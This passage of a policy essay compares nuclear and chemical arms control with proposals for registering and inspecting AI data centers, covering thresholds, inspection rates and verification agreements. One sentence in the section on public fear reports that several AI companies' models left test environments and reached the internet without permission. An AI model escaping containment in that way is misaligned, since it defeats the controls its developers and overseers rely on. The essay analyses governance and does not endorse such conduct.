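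They also disagree about chips and scale. Harack and colleagues think existing chip security features could allow a quick start, while Baker and colleagues doubt that those features would withstand a capable attacker. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to operations with thousands of chips. Harack and colleagues assume that training can be spread across small sites, so their checks would have to cover small data centers too.

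They also do not agree on an institution. The Uppsala group wants a new treaty organization. Krawec would start with independent researchers and a research program, perhaps attached to an existing body such as the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Baker and colleagues leave the choice open because governments may trust a third party more readily than a rival, but a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services.

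In practice, Baker and colleagues' approach differs most from the MIRI draft in the years before the new equipment exists. The MIRI draft would require operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Baker and colleagues would turn first to requests for clarification, focused investigations and more intrusive checks, and would keep shutdowns for extreme cases. Their approach would cost the industry much less, but it would let chips keep running while inspectors were still unsure what the chips were being used for.

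## The case against the analogy

A third group thinks the nuclear comparison misleads from the start. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI called for an IAEA for superintelligence, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By mid-June, Stewart had objected to the choice of model in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), and Foreign Policy (2023) had published an article that called building such a body in time "likely a pipe dream".

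The most prominent recent statement of this case is an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published in September 2026 and that Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, carried in Russian. The essay argues that nuclear history can inspire AI policy but does not offer a template for it, because the nuclear record is less impressive than admirers suppose and nuclear material is much easier to track than the components of AI. Private companies also build AI under commercial pressure, faster than governments can regulate it.

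People often treat these objections as one, but one concerns the technology, another incentives and another history. They also apply with different force to a treaty, which needs rivals to agree, and to a national registry, which needs only a law.

### Is AI harder to control than uranium?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Lauren Kahn set out the technical objection fifteen months earlier in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel whose members supply nuclear material to countries that want electricity and withhold it from countries that want bombs. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get without them.

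In Horowitz and Kahn's view, plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, and nothing in AI does. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. A few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate the supply chain for now, but Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, which export controls increase. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have.

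Trained models are even harder to contain. They are software, and companies profit by spreading them. Anyone can copy, transfer and adapt them, as Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the Foreign Affairs essay, also notes. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that tens of firms in many countries develop AI.

Horowitz and Kahn see two further differences. AI has uses in almost every industry, whereas the most politically important use of nuclear fission is the bomb. Also, a country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, so even one crude bomb changes its position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

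The cartel argument is strong against any plan that works by withholding chips, such as the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposes. It has little force against a national registry, which withholds nothing. A government doesn't need a monopoly on chips to make operators on its own territory report them, but it does need to find the data centers. Horowitz and Kahn also oversimplify the nuclear case. Many countries mine uranium, and the hard part is enriching it, which Pakistan learned to do. The nuclear bottleneck was partly industrial know-how, which also leaked.

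AI's generality is a weaker objection to the analogy than it seems. Horowitz and Kahn compare AI only with nuclear technology, but the Chemical Weapons Convention already covers the chemical industry, which is also general-purpose. Generality makes it hard to say what a data center must not do, but a government can still list data centers.

The point about gradual value may even help supporters of a registry. Inspectors must catch almost everything if a single hidden bomb can be decisive. But if the value of AI rises gradually, a small undeclared cluster gives its owner only a small advantage, so a registry with gaps is still useful. It would need to be nearly perfect only if a sudden leap to superintelligence is likely, as the MIRI researchers fear.

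The strongest technical objection to a registry is that models spread. A registry could show who was able to train the next leading model, but not who had downloaded existing models. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that freely available models a little behind the leaders may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. If so, controls on the largest clusters would leave most consequential uses of AI untouched.

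### Private companies and public fear

Governments designed and built nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas company executives make many of the important decisions about AI. Rebecca Gibbons develops this contrast in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks. An American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the heads of the leading AI companies have comparable personal power over the release of their models, though the harm from a release would come later, when other people misused the model. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

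AI has also had no event comparable to Hiroshima. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, the use of the bomb in 1945 turned fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that their models left test environments and reached the internet without permission, which alarmed Washington. But these incidents are remote from most people's lives and have caused no large-scale damage, so the essay argues that they are unlikely to sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight needs.

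Private ownership is a weak argument against a registry, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires reporting from private chemical companies, and it is arguably a reason to have one. A government knows where its own bomb factories are, but when private companies build AI, it may not know where all the large clusters are or who is renting them.

An international registry of AI data centers would be harder to establish than a domestic one, because a government can promise in a treaty only what it can make its companies do. No shock has built political support for either, and a domestic law needs that support too. President Biden's order on reporting large computing clusters lasted only fifteen months.

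### Daley's reference case

Company incentives are only part of the problem, because rival governments must also want a deal. Mark Daley examined this in an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks. He thinks arms control scholars have good tools for working out what a monitor can see and what access gives away. But some Cold War agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that the two were roughly equal and equally vulnerable, and an AI race that could end in a lasting monopoly may not provide that basis.

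To make the problem concrete, Daley imagines a demanding agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing on the chips that the agreement covered, and no such run could go ahead undeclared or unmonitored. The agreement would work like this:

1. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering.
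2. A secretariat run jointly by both countries would receive a narrow set of those records.
3. Its staff would compare the records with inventories of chips and other monitoring.
4. If the evidence pointed to a breach, the secretariat would ask for managed access, a visit in which the host may shield unrelated secrets.
5. The two governments would have settled beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what follows from one.

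The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was doing, without capping anyone's AI. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap but a useful one. He thinks both sides might accept it if they expect development to continue, if neither believes a small lead will become permanent, and if an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth. If a large enough lead is decisive, the country in front has no reason to give warning. Daley assumes the two sides have a shared interest and doesn't try to prove it. He notes that a real agreement would need other countries that host chips and cloud services to take part.

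His three warnings concern what happens next, and he argues that they compound, so improving one part of the system can make another worse. The first, drawn from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's theory of why arms control is rare, is that access that reassures one side can also show it the other's weak points. Limiting what monitors see protects secrets but leaves doubt. The second is that better AI tools for analyzing the records catch more cheating but also let a rival infer more secrets from the same data. The third is that opponents at home can use any remaining doubt to demand more access, which exposes more secrets.

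Suppose American monitors ask for power readings from Chinese data centers every second instead of every hour, to help them tell training from ordinary use. The finer readings might also reveal how a Chinese company organizes its training, so Beijing insists on making them less precise. Senators who dislike the agreement then ask what China is hiding.

Daley's reading of the 1963 test-ban talks suggests that better sensors can't end this argument. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the number of inspections each side proposed was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept.

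Daley shows that the loop is possible but doesn't measure how strong it is, so it remains unclear whether it would wreck a particular agreement. His argument also depends on a rival doing the monitoring. In a national registry, a company reports to its own government, which leaves the risk of commercial leaks but removes most of the military danger. Daley's secretariat would also need chip inventories to compare with the companies' records, so his own agreement would include something close to a compute registry.

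### Did the nuclear rules work?

The Foreign Affairs essay gives most of its historical argument to the claim that luck, cost and superpower pressure did much of the work that people credit to institutions. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today, which looks like a triumph for the NPT and the IAEA. The essay offers other explanations:

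- South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programs under heavy American pressure, which came with security guarantees and threats to end military support.
- Israeli air strikes destroyed the programs of Iraq and Syria, and Libya abandoned its own under American and British pressure.
- Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb cost too much.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads as apartheid ended.

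The regime did not stop India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan from acquiring nuclear weapons, and even China and France did not join the NPT until 1992. The essay also doubts that the 81 years without nuclear war are evidence of success. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine nearly used a nuclear torpedo, and American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear presence there.

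The near misses have almost no bearing on a registry, because they concern crises between countries that already had nuclear weapons. The list of abandoned programs is more relevant, but it shows why governments gave up the bomb and is little help in judging whether their declarations were accurate. Pressure also depends on information, since Washington could press Taiwan only because it knew what Taiwan was doing. An official record of sites and materials can help reveal discrepancies.

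Of the four countries that built nuclear weapons despite the regime, three never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The countries most determined to build dangerous AI could likewise stay out of an AI treaty or leave it. A company can't opt out of the national law where its data center is located, although it could build its next one in another country.

History gives strong reason to doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would by itself stop a determined government, but much less reason to doubt that governments can collect accurate lists of industrial sites.

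### What the critics would do instead

Horowitz and Kahn want to improve existing institutions. Their models include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. These set standards for things that many people and countries use, and Horowitz and Kahn think AI standards could build trust in the same way. They argue that working on an IAEA for AI takes time away from these efforts.

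The FDA is an awkward model for anyone who hopes to avoid declarations, because American law requires drug manufacturers to register their plants with the agency every year, and the agency inspects them. Someone who rejects the nuclear analogy completely could still end up supporting a registry with inspections.

LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast with two nuclear policy specialists, that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. This is another reason not to start with a treaty and, if anything, it favors a national registry. The Carnegie Endowment expects a patchwork of institutions with different jobs instead of a single agency, and a registry could be one of them.

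The American government has so far chosen something lighter. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. None of the critics above designed it, but it is the main working alternative to an inspectorate. The National Law Review describes four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats.
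2. An internal team checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

These layers deal with how a model behaves, which a list of buildings can't show. But the accord is voluntary, with no penalties or supervising agency, and it doesn't define an independent auditor or require anyone to publish the results. Unlike a CWC declaration, the findings don't have to go beyond the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to report where its data centers are or what they contain.

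In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, a former negotiator for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States applies that committee's standards to the accord. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord instead records what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do, and nobody can prove that a company has violated a statement of belief. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards. The accord also doesn't change their commercial reasons to keep pushing ahead.

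The document leaves room for its steps to become law later. For now, critics of the nuclear model can cite it as evidence that companies accept the idea of outside auditors, but not that the audits work.

### How the other two camps reply

Researchers who would copy most of the nuclear rules concede much of the historical argument, which is why the MIRI draft is stricter than the NPT. Their answer on chips is that Chinese factories could defeat a cartel that excludes China but would not defeat an agreement that China helps to run. Supporters of such an agreement can also treat the likely end of today's concentrated supply chain as a reason to start counting chips now.

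Supporters of partial borrowing reply that governments could adopt single methods without copying the whole institution that critics attack. *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter that Panda (2026) wrote with a co-author, argues that AI verification can learn from the long and difficult history of nuclear verification. It warns against planning for the worst case and stresses how much depends on tedious definitions. It also recommends starting technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. This partly answers the objection about speed, because experts can prepare methods before governments are ready to negotiate.

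In RWTH Aachen's *can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, questions the critics' common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that governments drew it through years of political, legal and technical bargaining. They adopted the instruments they could agree on, even when more foolproof ones existed. Her history weakens the claim that AI is uniquely ambiguous, although nuclear negotiators could at least argue about a quantity of enriched uranium that both sides could measure.

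Neither camp has a good answer for models already in circulation. Supporters of strict limits would try to prevent dangerous models from being trained, which does nothing about the ones people have already copied.

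## Which sites must declare: thresholds and tiers

A registry can't recall models already in circulation, so its value depends on listing the sites that could train new ones. The chemical and nuclear systems choose their sites differently. The CWC sets a reporting threshold and an inspection threshold for each class of chemical. Nuclear safeguards cover almost all nuclear material, and the IAEA uses quantities mainly to decide how closely to inspect.

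### The chemical tiers

The limits below apply to one site over one calendar year.

| Tier | Declaration limit | Inspection limit | Notice of a routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams of all Schedule 1 chemicals together | None: every declared site is open to inspection | 24 hours (72 before a first visit) |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
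| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) | 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals together, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes under either rule | 120 hours |

The reporting thresholds range from 100 grams to 200 tonnes because the drafters could rank chemicals by danger. Schedule 1 includes sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no use outside research and medicine. It is the only tier that also limits how much a country may hold, to one tonne of these chemicals in total.

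Schedule 2 mostly contains ingredients of warfare agents that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas. The thresholds apply to sites that make, process or consume these chemicals, since a customer could divert an ingredient as easily as its producer. Schedule 3 covers bulk chemicals such as phosgene, and only producers report.

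The inspection limit is exactly ten times the declaration limit only for Schedule 2, though NACWC's *Thresholds*, a page by India's national authority, describes this as the general ratio. For Schedule 3 the inspection limit is less than seven times the declaration limit, and the main OCPF limit is the same for both purposes. As a result, half of the declared Schedule 2 sites were large enough for inspection at the end of 2024 (229 of 457), against 96% of OCPFs (4,441 of 4,617), according to the OPCW (2025). A separate inspection limit reduces the inspectors' workload only if many sites fall between it and the declaration limit.

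### Plants that report because of what they could make

The OCPF rule is the nearest parallel to a compute registry because it covers plants that make nothing on the treaty's lists. Its purpose is to identify sites that could produce warfare agents or their ingredients, according to the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), which applied the treaty to American companies.

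The treaty's verification annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets the thresholds. A site reports if it made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals" in the previous year. These are carbon compounds with a definite chemical identity, apart from a few simple ones such as carbon dioxide. A site also reports if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

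Those three elements get a lower limit because they appear in the best-known warfare agents. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard gas contains sulfur. A factory that handles compounds of these elements in bulk is more likely to have the corrosion-resistant vessels and the skills needed to make such agents.

A site that makes 120 tonnes of a solvent and 90 tonnes of a dye ingredient has to report, because its total of 210 tonnes exceeds the 200-tonne threshold. A site that makes only 35 tonnes of a flame retardant containing phosphorus also has to report, because the threshold for a single phosphorus compound is 30 tonnes. But a plant that makes 25 tonnes each of three phosphorus compounds doesn't, because no single compound exceeds 30 tonnes and the total is only 75. This last plant changes products often and may be the easiest of the three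 to adapt to weapons work.

Annual output is a rough guide to capability, because a factory built to make one bulk chemical around the clock can be hard to convert but will easily exceed 200 tonnes. The drafters removed some irrelevant sites, including many oil refineries, by leaving out those that make only hydrocarbons or explosives, but they could not remove them all.

A registry of AI data centers would avoid part of this problem by counting installed chips, whether or not they are in use. The OCPF list depends on the previous year's output, so a half-idle factory can drop off it with all its equipment in place. But the number of chips doesn't fully determine what a cluster can do. Training a large model on thousands of chips requires very fast links between them, while answering users' requests often doesn't. A registry could therefore set a lower threshold for clusters with fast networks,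 as the chemical rule does for plants making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

The annex also required governments to file their first OCPF lists within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for them, but it delayed inspections of these sites until the treaty's fourth year, which began in the spring of 2000. Negotiators who could agree on listing AI data centers but not yet on inspecting them could cite this as a precedent.

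### How many sites get a visit

The OPCW picks Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs for inspection largely at random. For OCPFs, the annex calls for software that weights the selection by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each site. Members' proposals can also affect the weights. No OCPF can receive more than two inspections a year.

Each country also has a yearly cap on its Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections combined. The cap is three plus 5% of the sites it has declared in those two tiers, or 20, whichever is lower.

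| Declared sites | Three plus 5% | Most inspections in a year | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 500 | 28 | 20 | 4% |

The cap of 20 inspections a year applies once a country has 340 sites. Beyond that, each new factory lowers every factory's chance of being inspected. China has the largest chemical industry, according to UNODA, but it still receives at most 20 of these inspections a year. If a compute treaty copied the cap, the countries with the most data centers would have the smallest share of them inspected. The cap made sense for chemicals partly because it spread the burden among many countries. The largest AI clusters are in far fewer places, so it would be better to base a cap on a share of each country's computing capacity than on a number of sites.

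In practice, money limits the number of inspections before the caps do. Without the limit of 20, the total could approach 490 visits a year if every country with declared sites received its full quota. The OPCW made 147 such visits in 2024. The next table compares that year's inspections in all four tiers with the number of sites open to inspection.

| Tier | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2024 | Average years between visits at that rate |
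|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 25 |

The intervals are averages, and individual sites vary. For example, some sites fall into more than one tier, and the OPCW counts a visit under one tier as a previous inspection when it randomly selects Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs to inspect.

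The number of inspections has not recovered from the pandemic. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. In a budget decision issued in November 2025, its members approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India (2025) urged the organization to carry out all 241 in 2027, which it called a return to the previous level, not an increase. The 2027 figure could still change. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reported that members would consider changes to that year's budget in November 2026. Even with 241 inspections a year, the average gap between inspections of a site would be 21 years.

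Inspectors recorded no unresolved uncertainties in 2024, though they marked issues for further attention at 11 sites and recommended fuller declarations after 108 visits. Three of the 137 OCPF visits went to sites that should not have been open to inspection, because of errors in their declarations. That rate is low, but it doesn't measure how many sites should have been on the list and weren't.

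A 3% annual chance of inspection would be much too low for a data center. If each year's selection were independent and every site had the same odds, a site would have an 86% chance of going five years without a visit, and many operators would have replaced their chips by then. Such odds are acceptable in the chemical system because its most dangerous materials are in small tiers that inspectors visit often. A compute registry would have to separate the more dangerous sites from the rest using only size and network speed.

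### What the IAEA counts as enough

The best-known nuclear number, 8 kg of plutonium, is one of the IAEA's "significant quantities", not a reporting threshold. Each is the approximate amount of a material at which the agency can't rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Critics have long called the plutonium figure too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg.

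Inspectors try to detect the loss of one significant quantity of nuclear material within a set time, which depends on how quickly a government could turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Standard detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated and not irradiated | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), not irradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
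| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

Plutonium metal could be made into bomb parts in about a week, whereas low-enriched uranium would first need much more enrichment. The IAEA's time goals for detecting diversion can be longer in countries where it has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use.

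Nuclear safeguards set a low threshold for reporting. In non-nuclear-weapon states with full safeguards, the complete accounting rules apply once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Ore and less refined material fall under lighter rules, mainly reports of imports and exports. A government can ask the IAEA to exempt small stocks, up to 1 kg in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and 20 tonnes each of thorium and the most depleted uranium.

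A formula puts different grades of uranium on one scale. For uranium enriched above the natural level but below 20%, the amount counted toward the 1 kg exemption limit is the weight times five times the square of the enrichment. A country could therefore exempt 100 kg at 4% enrichment, which counts as 0.8 kg, but not 100 kg at 10%, which counts as 5 kg. American export rules similarly use TPP to put different chips on one scale.

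Countries with almost no nuclear activity can have a small quantities protocol, an addition to their safeguards agreement that suspends most of its reporting and inspection rules. The original version, from the 1970s, was open to any country whose stock of nuclear material was below the exemption limits and that kept none of it in a nuclear facility. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that this gave inspectors too little information. The revised version excludes countries that have a nuclear facility or have decided to build one. It also requires an initial report on all nuclear material and lets the agency inspect.

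Roughly 100 countries have a small quantities protocol, and some kept the old text for years. Saudi Arabia was still using it while building its first research reactor, and did not ask to give it up until 2024. The lightest tier of any system attracts countries and companies that want less attention, so a compute registry should move sites out of that tier automatically when they pass a limit, whether or not the operator agrees.

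The nuclear rules set one threshold for how much material a site can hold before it must report, and another, called a significant quantity, for how much would cause concern if it went missing. AI proposals often use a single number for both. A significant quantity of compute would be harder to define than the 8 kg used for plutonium, because fewer chips can do the same amount of computing if they run for longer.

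On the MIRI draft's assumptions, an H100 sustains about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, 16 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and 1,000 chips would take 12 days. Losing track of 16 chips for two years would therefore matter about as much as losing track of 1,000 for two weeks. An inspectorate would need a figure for chips multiplied by time, which an annual count can't provide.

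### Compute thresholds governments have tried

The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required reports on computing clusters that were in one data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and theoretically capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would finish a 10²⁶-operation run in under 12 days, so the two thresholds were well matched.

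The order didn't specify the length of the numbers in the calculations. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, so the limit could mean about 100,000 H100s or about 50,000.

Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. This is the closest AI rules have come to a chemical schedule, because the threshold was 1,000 times lower for a more worrying subject. A registry of sites couldn't use such a tier unless operators declared what each building was for.

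In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to turn the order into regular reporting. Companies would have reported every quarter on runs and clusters above the limits, including those they planned for the next six months. The rule would have raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, and BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the limits. The order was revoked in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. A 2025 California law still uses the order's 10²⁶ figure to define the developers it covers.

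The European Union has one threshold for AI models and another for data centers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission, which results in a list of models. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centers to report every year if their computing equipment is designed to draw at least 500 kilowatts. They submit energy and water use, waste heat and similar figures to a European database. Defense and civil protection sites are exempt.

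The 500-kilowatt rule shows that governments can list thousands of ordinary data centers by a single physical measure. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the limit corresponds to about 400 of these chips. But the rule also covers sites full of web servers and may miss one with 300 AI chips. Like the OCPF rule, it covers many sites that would not interest a weapons inspector. Grid companies already know how much power a site draws, which is an advantage over a chip count.

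Scher and colleagues define a cluster much more broadly than the American order did. Their limit of 16 H100s applies to chips in the same place, chips linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, and any chips networked to work on the same job. They chose that speed because ordinary internet connections outside data centers are slower. A group of chips with more memory than 16 H100s also counts, even if it is slower, because memory can help a developer spread training over several places.

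| Rule | Limit | Rough equivalent in H100s | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents, or the same total memory | 16 | Proposal |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | 400 | In force |
| BIS export license rule | 12 million TPP | 750 | Issued in November 2026 |
| US order of 2023 | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,000 to 100,000 | Revoked in January 2025 |

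The highest limit is at least 3,000 times the lowest, mostly because the limits serve different purposes. The MIRI researchers want to make a forbidden run impractical on any unmonitored cluster, whereas the 2023 order was meant to inform the US government about a handful of leading companies. Calculations about chips can't determine which purpose a registry should serve.

### Three tiers, as an illustration

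The table below sketches a possible compute version of the CWC tiers. The numbers are illustrative, and no government has proposed them. The time column assumes the same sustained speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100.

| Tier | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Operator files | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 1,000 to 10,000 | About 3 years to 4 months | Owner, address and a range for capacity, once a year | A random sample, as for OCPFs |
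| Audited | 10,000 to 100,000 | 4 months to 12 days | An inventory of chips and links, every quarter | Regular visits, as for Schedule 2 |
| Watched | Over 100,000 | 12 days or less | The same inventory, plus notice of changes | Constant monitoring between visits |

The lowest threshold is 1,000 chips because the MIRI researchers are unsure whether intelligence services could find sites of that size. A lower threshold would require reports that outsiders had little chance of checking. The upper tiers follow the IAEA's logic of matching the interval between checks to the time an operator would need to cheat. A yearly visit to a site with 100,000 chips would be almost useless, since the operator could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than two weeks.

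The scheme borrows the two-limit structure of Schedule 2. A site with 3,000 chips has to appear on the list but would rarely be inspected. A small chance of a visit might be enough if the registry is meant to catch models trained with 10²⁶ operations, which would take such a site about a year. It is less likely to be enough for models trained with 10²⁴ operations, which the site could finish in four days.

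### Splitting a cluster

A company that puts 900 chips in each of 12 buildings has 10,800 chips, enough for the middle tier, but no building reaches 1,000. If fast links let the buildings work together, the company has an undeclared cluster of a size the registry was designed to audit.

A chemical company could also stay under the threshold by splitting production among sites, because the CWC counts each site's output separately. But it would have to pay for duplicate reactors, pipes and staff. Splitting chips among data centers is cheaper, particularly if developers can train across sites with little loss of speed, as the Oxford researchers assume. The nuclear exemptions are a better model here because they apply to a country's whole stock, so dividing uranium among ten warehouses gains nothing.

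The equivalent for compute would be to add up all the chips that one company owns or controls. This would close the simplest loophole, but it would also list companies that run many small, unconnected sites near their customers. It would still miss a developer who rents 900 chips from each of 12 cloud companies. Each cloud company could truthfully report that it was under the limit for that site, or that it did not know about the other 11.

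A limit based on network links deals with some of these cases. The BIS rule of November 2026 counts several linked data centers together, and the MIRI draft also counts chips that work on the same job, whatever the speed of the connection. The draft also forbids owners from splitting a cluster to avoid the limit or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. These clauses would help punish violators, but inspectors would still have to discover the violations.

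A developer could similarly stay below a limit on training runs by further training a large existing model, so the MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for additional training of models that predate the treaty. Limits on runs and on sites would both need rules defining what counts as a single run or a single site.

### When the chips get better

Thresholds for chemicals stay useful for a long time because a tonne of phosgene doesn't change, but thresholds for computing become outdated within months because chips get faster. If the next generation of chips is three times as fast as the H100, a site needs only 334 of them to reach 1,000 H100-equivalents, so a threshold in operations per second covers sites with fewer and fewer chips. A threshold in number of chips, by contrast, lets increasingly powerful sites go undeclared.

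The rules for counting operations also matter. Engineers increasingly train models with shorter numbers, which lets a chip do more operations per second. TPP corrects for this by accounting for the length of the numbers. For training runs, Scher and colleagues would convert the total to 16-bit operations and use the higher of that figure and the raw total, so that a developer couldn't reduce its count by changing number formats.

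In 1999, a company asked the Department of Commerce to list every regulated chemical by its registry number. The department refused because it estimated that at least 25,000 chemicals were covered and that new ones appeared daily. The chemical schedules address this partly by naming families of chemicals. Computing rules can similarly regulate performance instead of listing products such as "H100", since a list would be out of date with the next release.

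Even lists that cover whole families of chemicals go out of date. The schedules did not change from 1997 until 2019, according to the 2022 revision of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*. Members then added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The delay did limited harm because the treaty's ban on weapons also covers unlisted chemicals, so only the reporting duties lagged. A compute registry has no such ban, so a site that falls below an outdated threshold is not covered at all.

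The CWC's procedure for technical changes is faster than this history suggests. If no member objects, a change to the schedules can take effect in about a year. But the compute used in frontier training has been doubling roughly every six months, so it would grow fourfold in that time. Over three years it would grow 64-fold, and a threshold that initially covered only the leading companies would cover many ordinary ones.

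Better algorithms are a reason to lower the limit each year, while the industry's growth is a reason to raise it, so that inspectors aren't overwhelmed. A registry meant to follow the leading developers could set its limit at a share of the largest declared cluster's capacity, say 1%, so that the limit rises as that cluster grows. A registry meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability would have to lower its limit as algorithms improve.

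The MIRI draft lets officials change the limits. Its Director-General could do so immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This is much quicker than the chemical procedure. However, either government could block a permanent change, perhaps because a stricter limit would cost its own companies more than its rival's.

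### Signs of a well-placed threshold

The simplest test of a reporting threshold is whether a forbidden job would take longer on the largest exempt site than the interval between checks. If it would, the threshold is probably low enough. With a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take at least three years on one undeclared site, so yearly searches for hidden clusters would have several chances to find it. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take 12 days and could finish between searches. The same threshold could therefore work for a ban on the largest runs but fail completely for the MIRI draft's ban, which covers runs of 10²⁴.

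The number of declared sites must also match the inspectorate's capacity. If the agency can visit only 3% of sites a year, as the OPCW does with OCPFs, many sites will be on record but rarely or never inspected. This may be fine for small sites, but before setting the threshold, the agency should work out how often it can inspect the large ones. It should also track how many of its visits go to irrelevant sites. Three such OCPF visits out of 137 is tolerable, but 100 would mean that the definition needed work.

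Regulators should also check how many sites have slightly fewer than 1,000 chips, which building permits, power contracts and chip sales could reveal. If many sites had about 950 chips and few had 1,050, that would suggest companies were limiting the size of their data centers to avoid declaring them.

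## Who collects the declarations: national authorities

Companies report to their own government because treaties bind governments, and the OPCW can't fine a company or prosecute its managers. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) therefore requires each member to ban chemical weapons work by people and companies on its territory, back the ban with criminal law, and name a "National Authority" to deal with the OPCW. The OPCW says national laws are especially important because its checks are intrusive and cover private firms. The National Authority also has to find the firms that should be reporting, which a foreign body would do badly.

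### One declaration, from factory to The Hague

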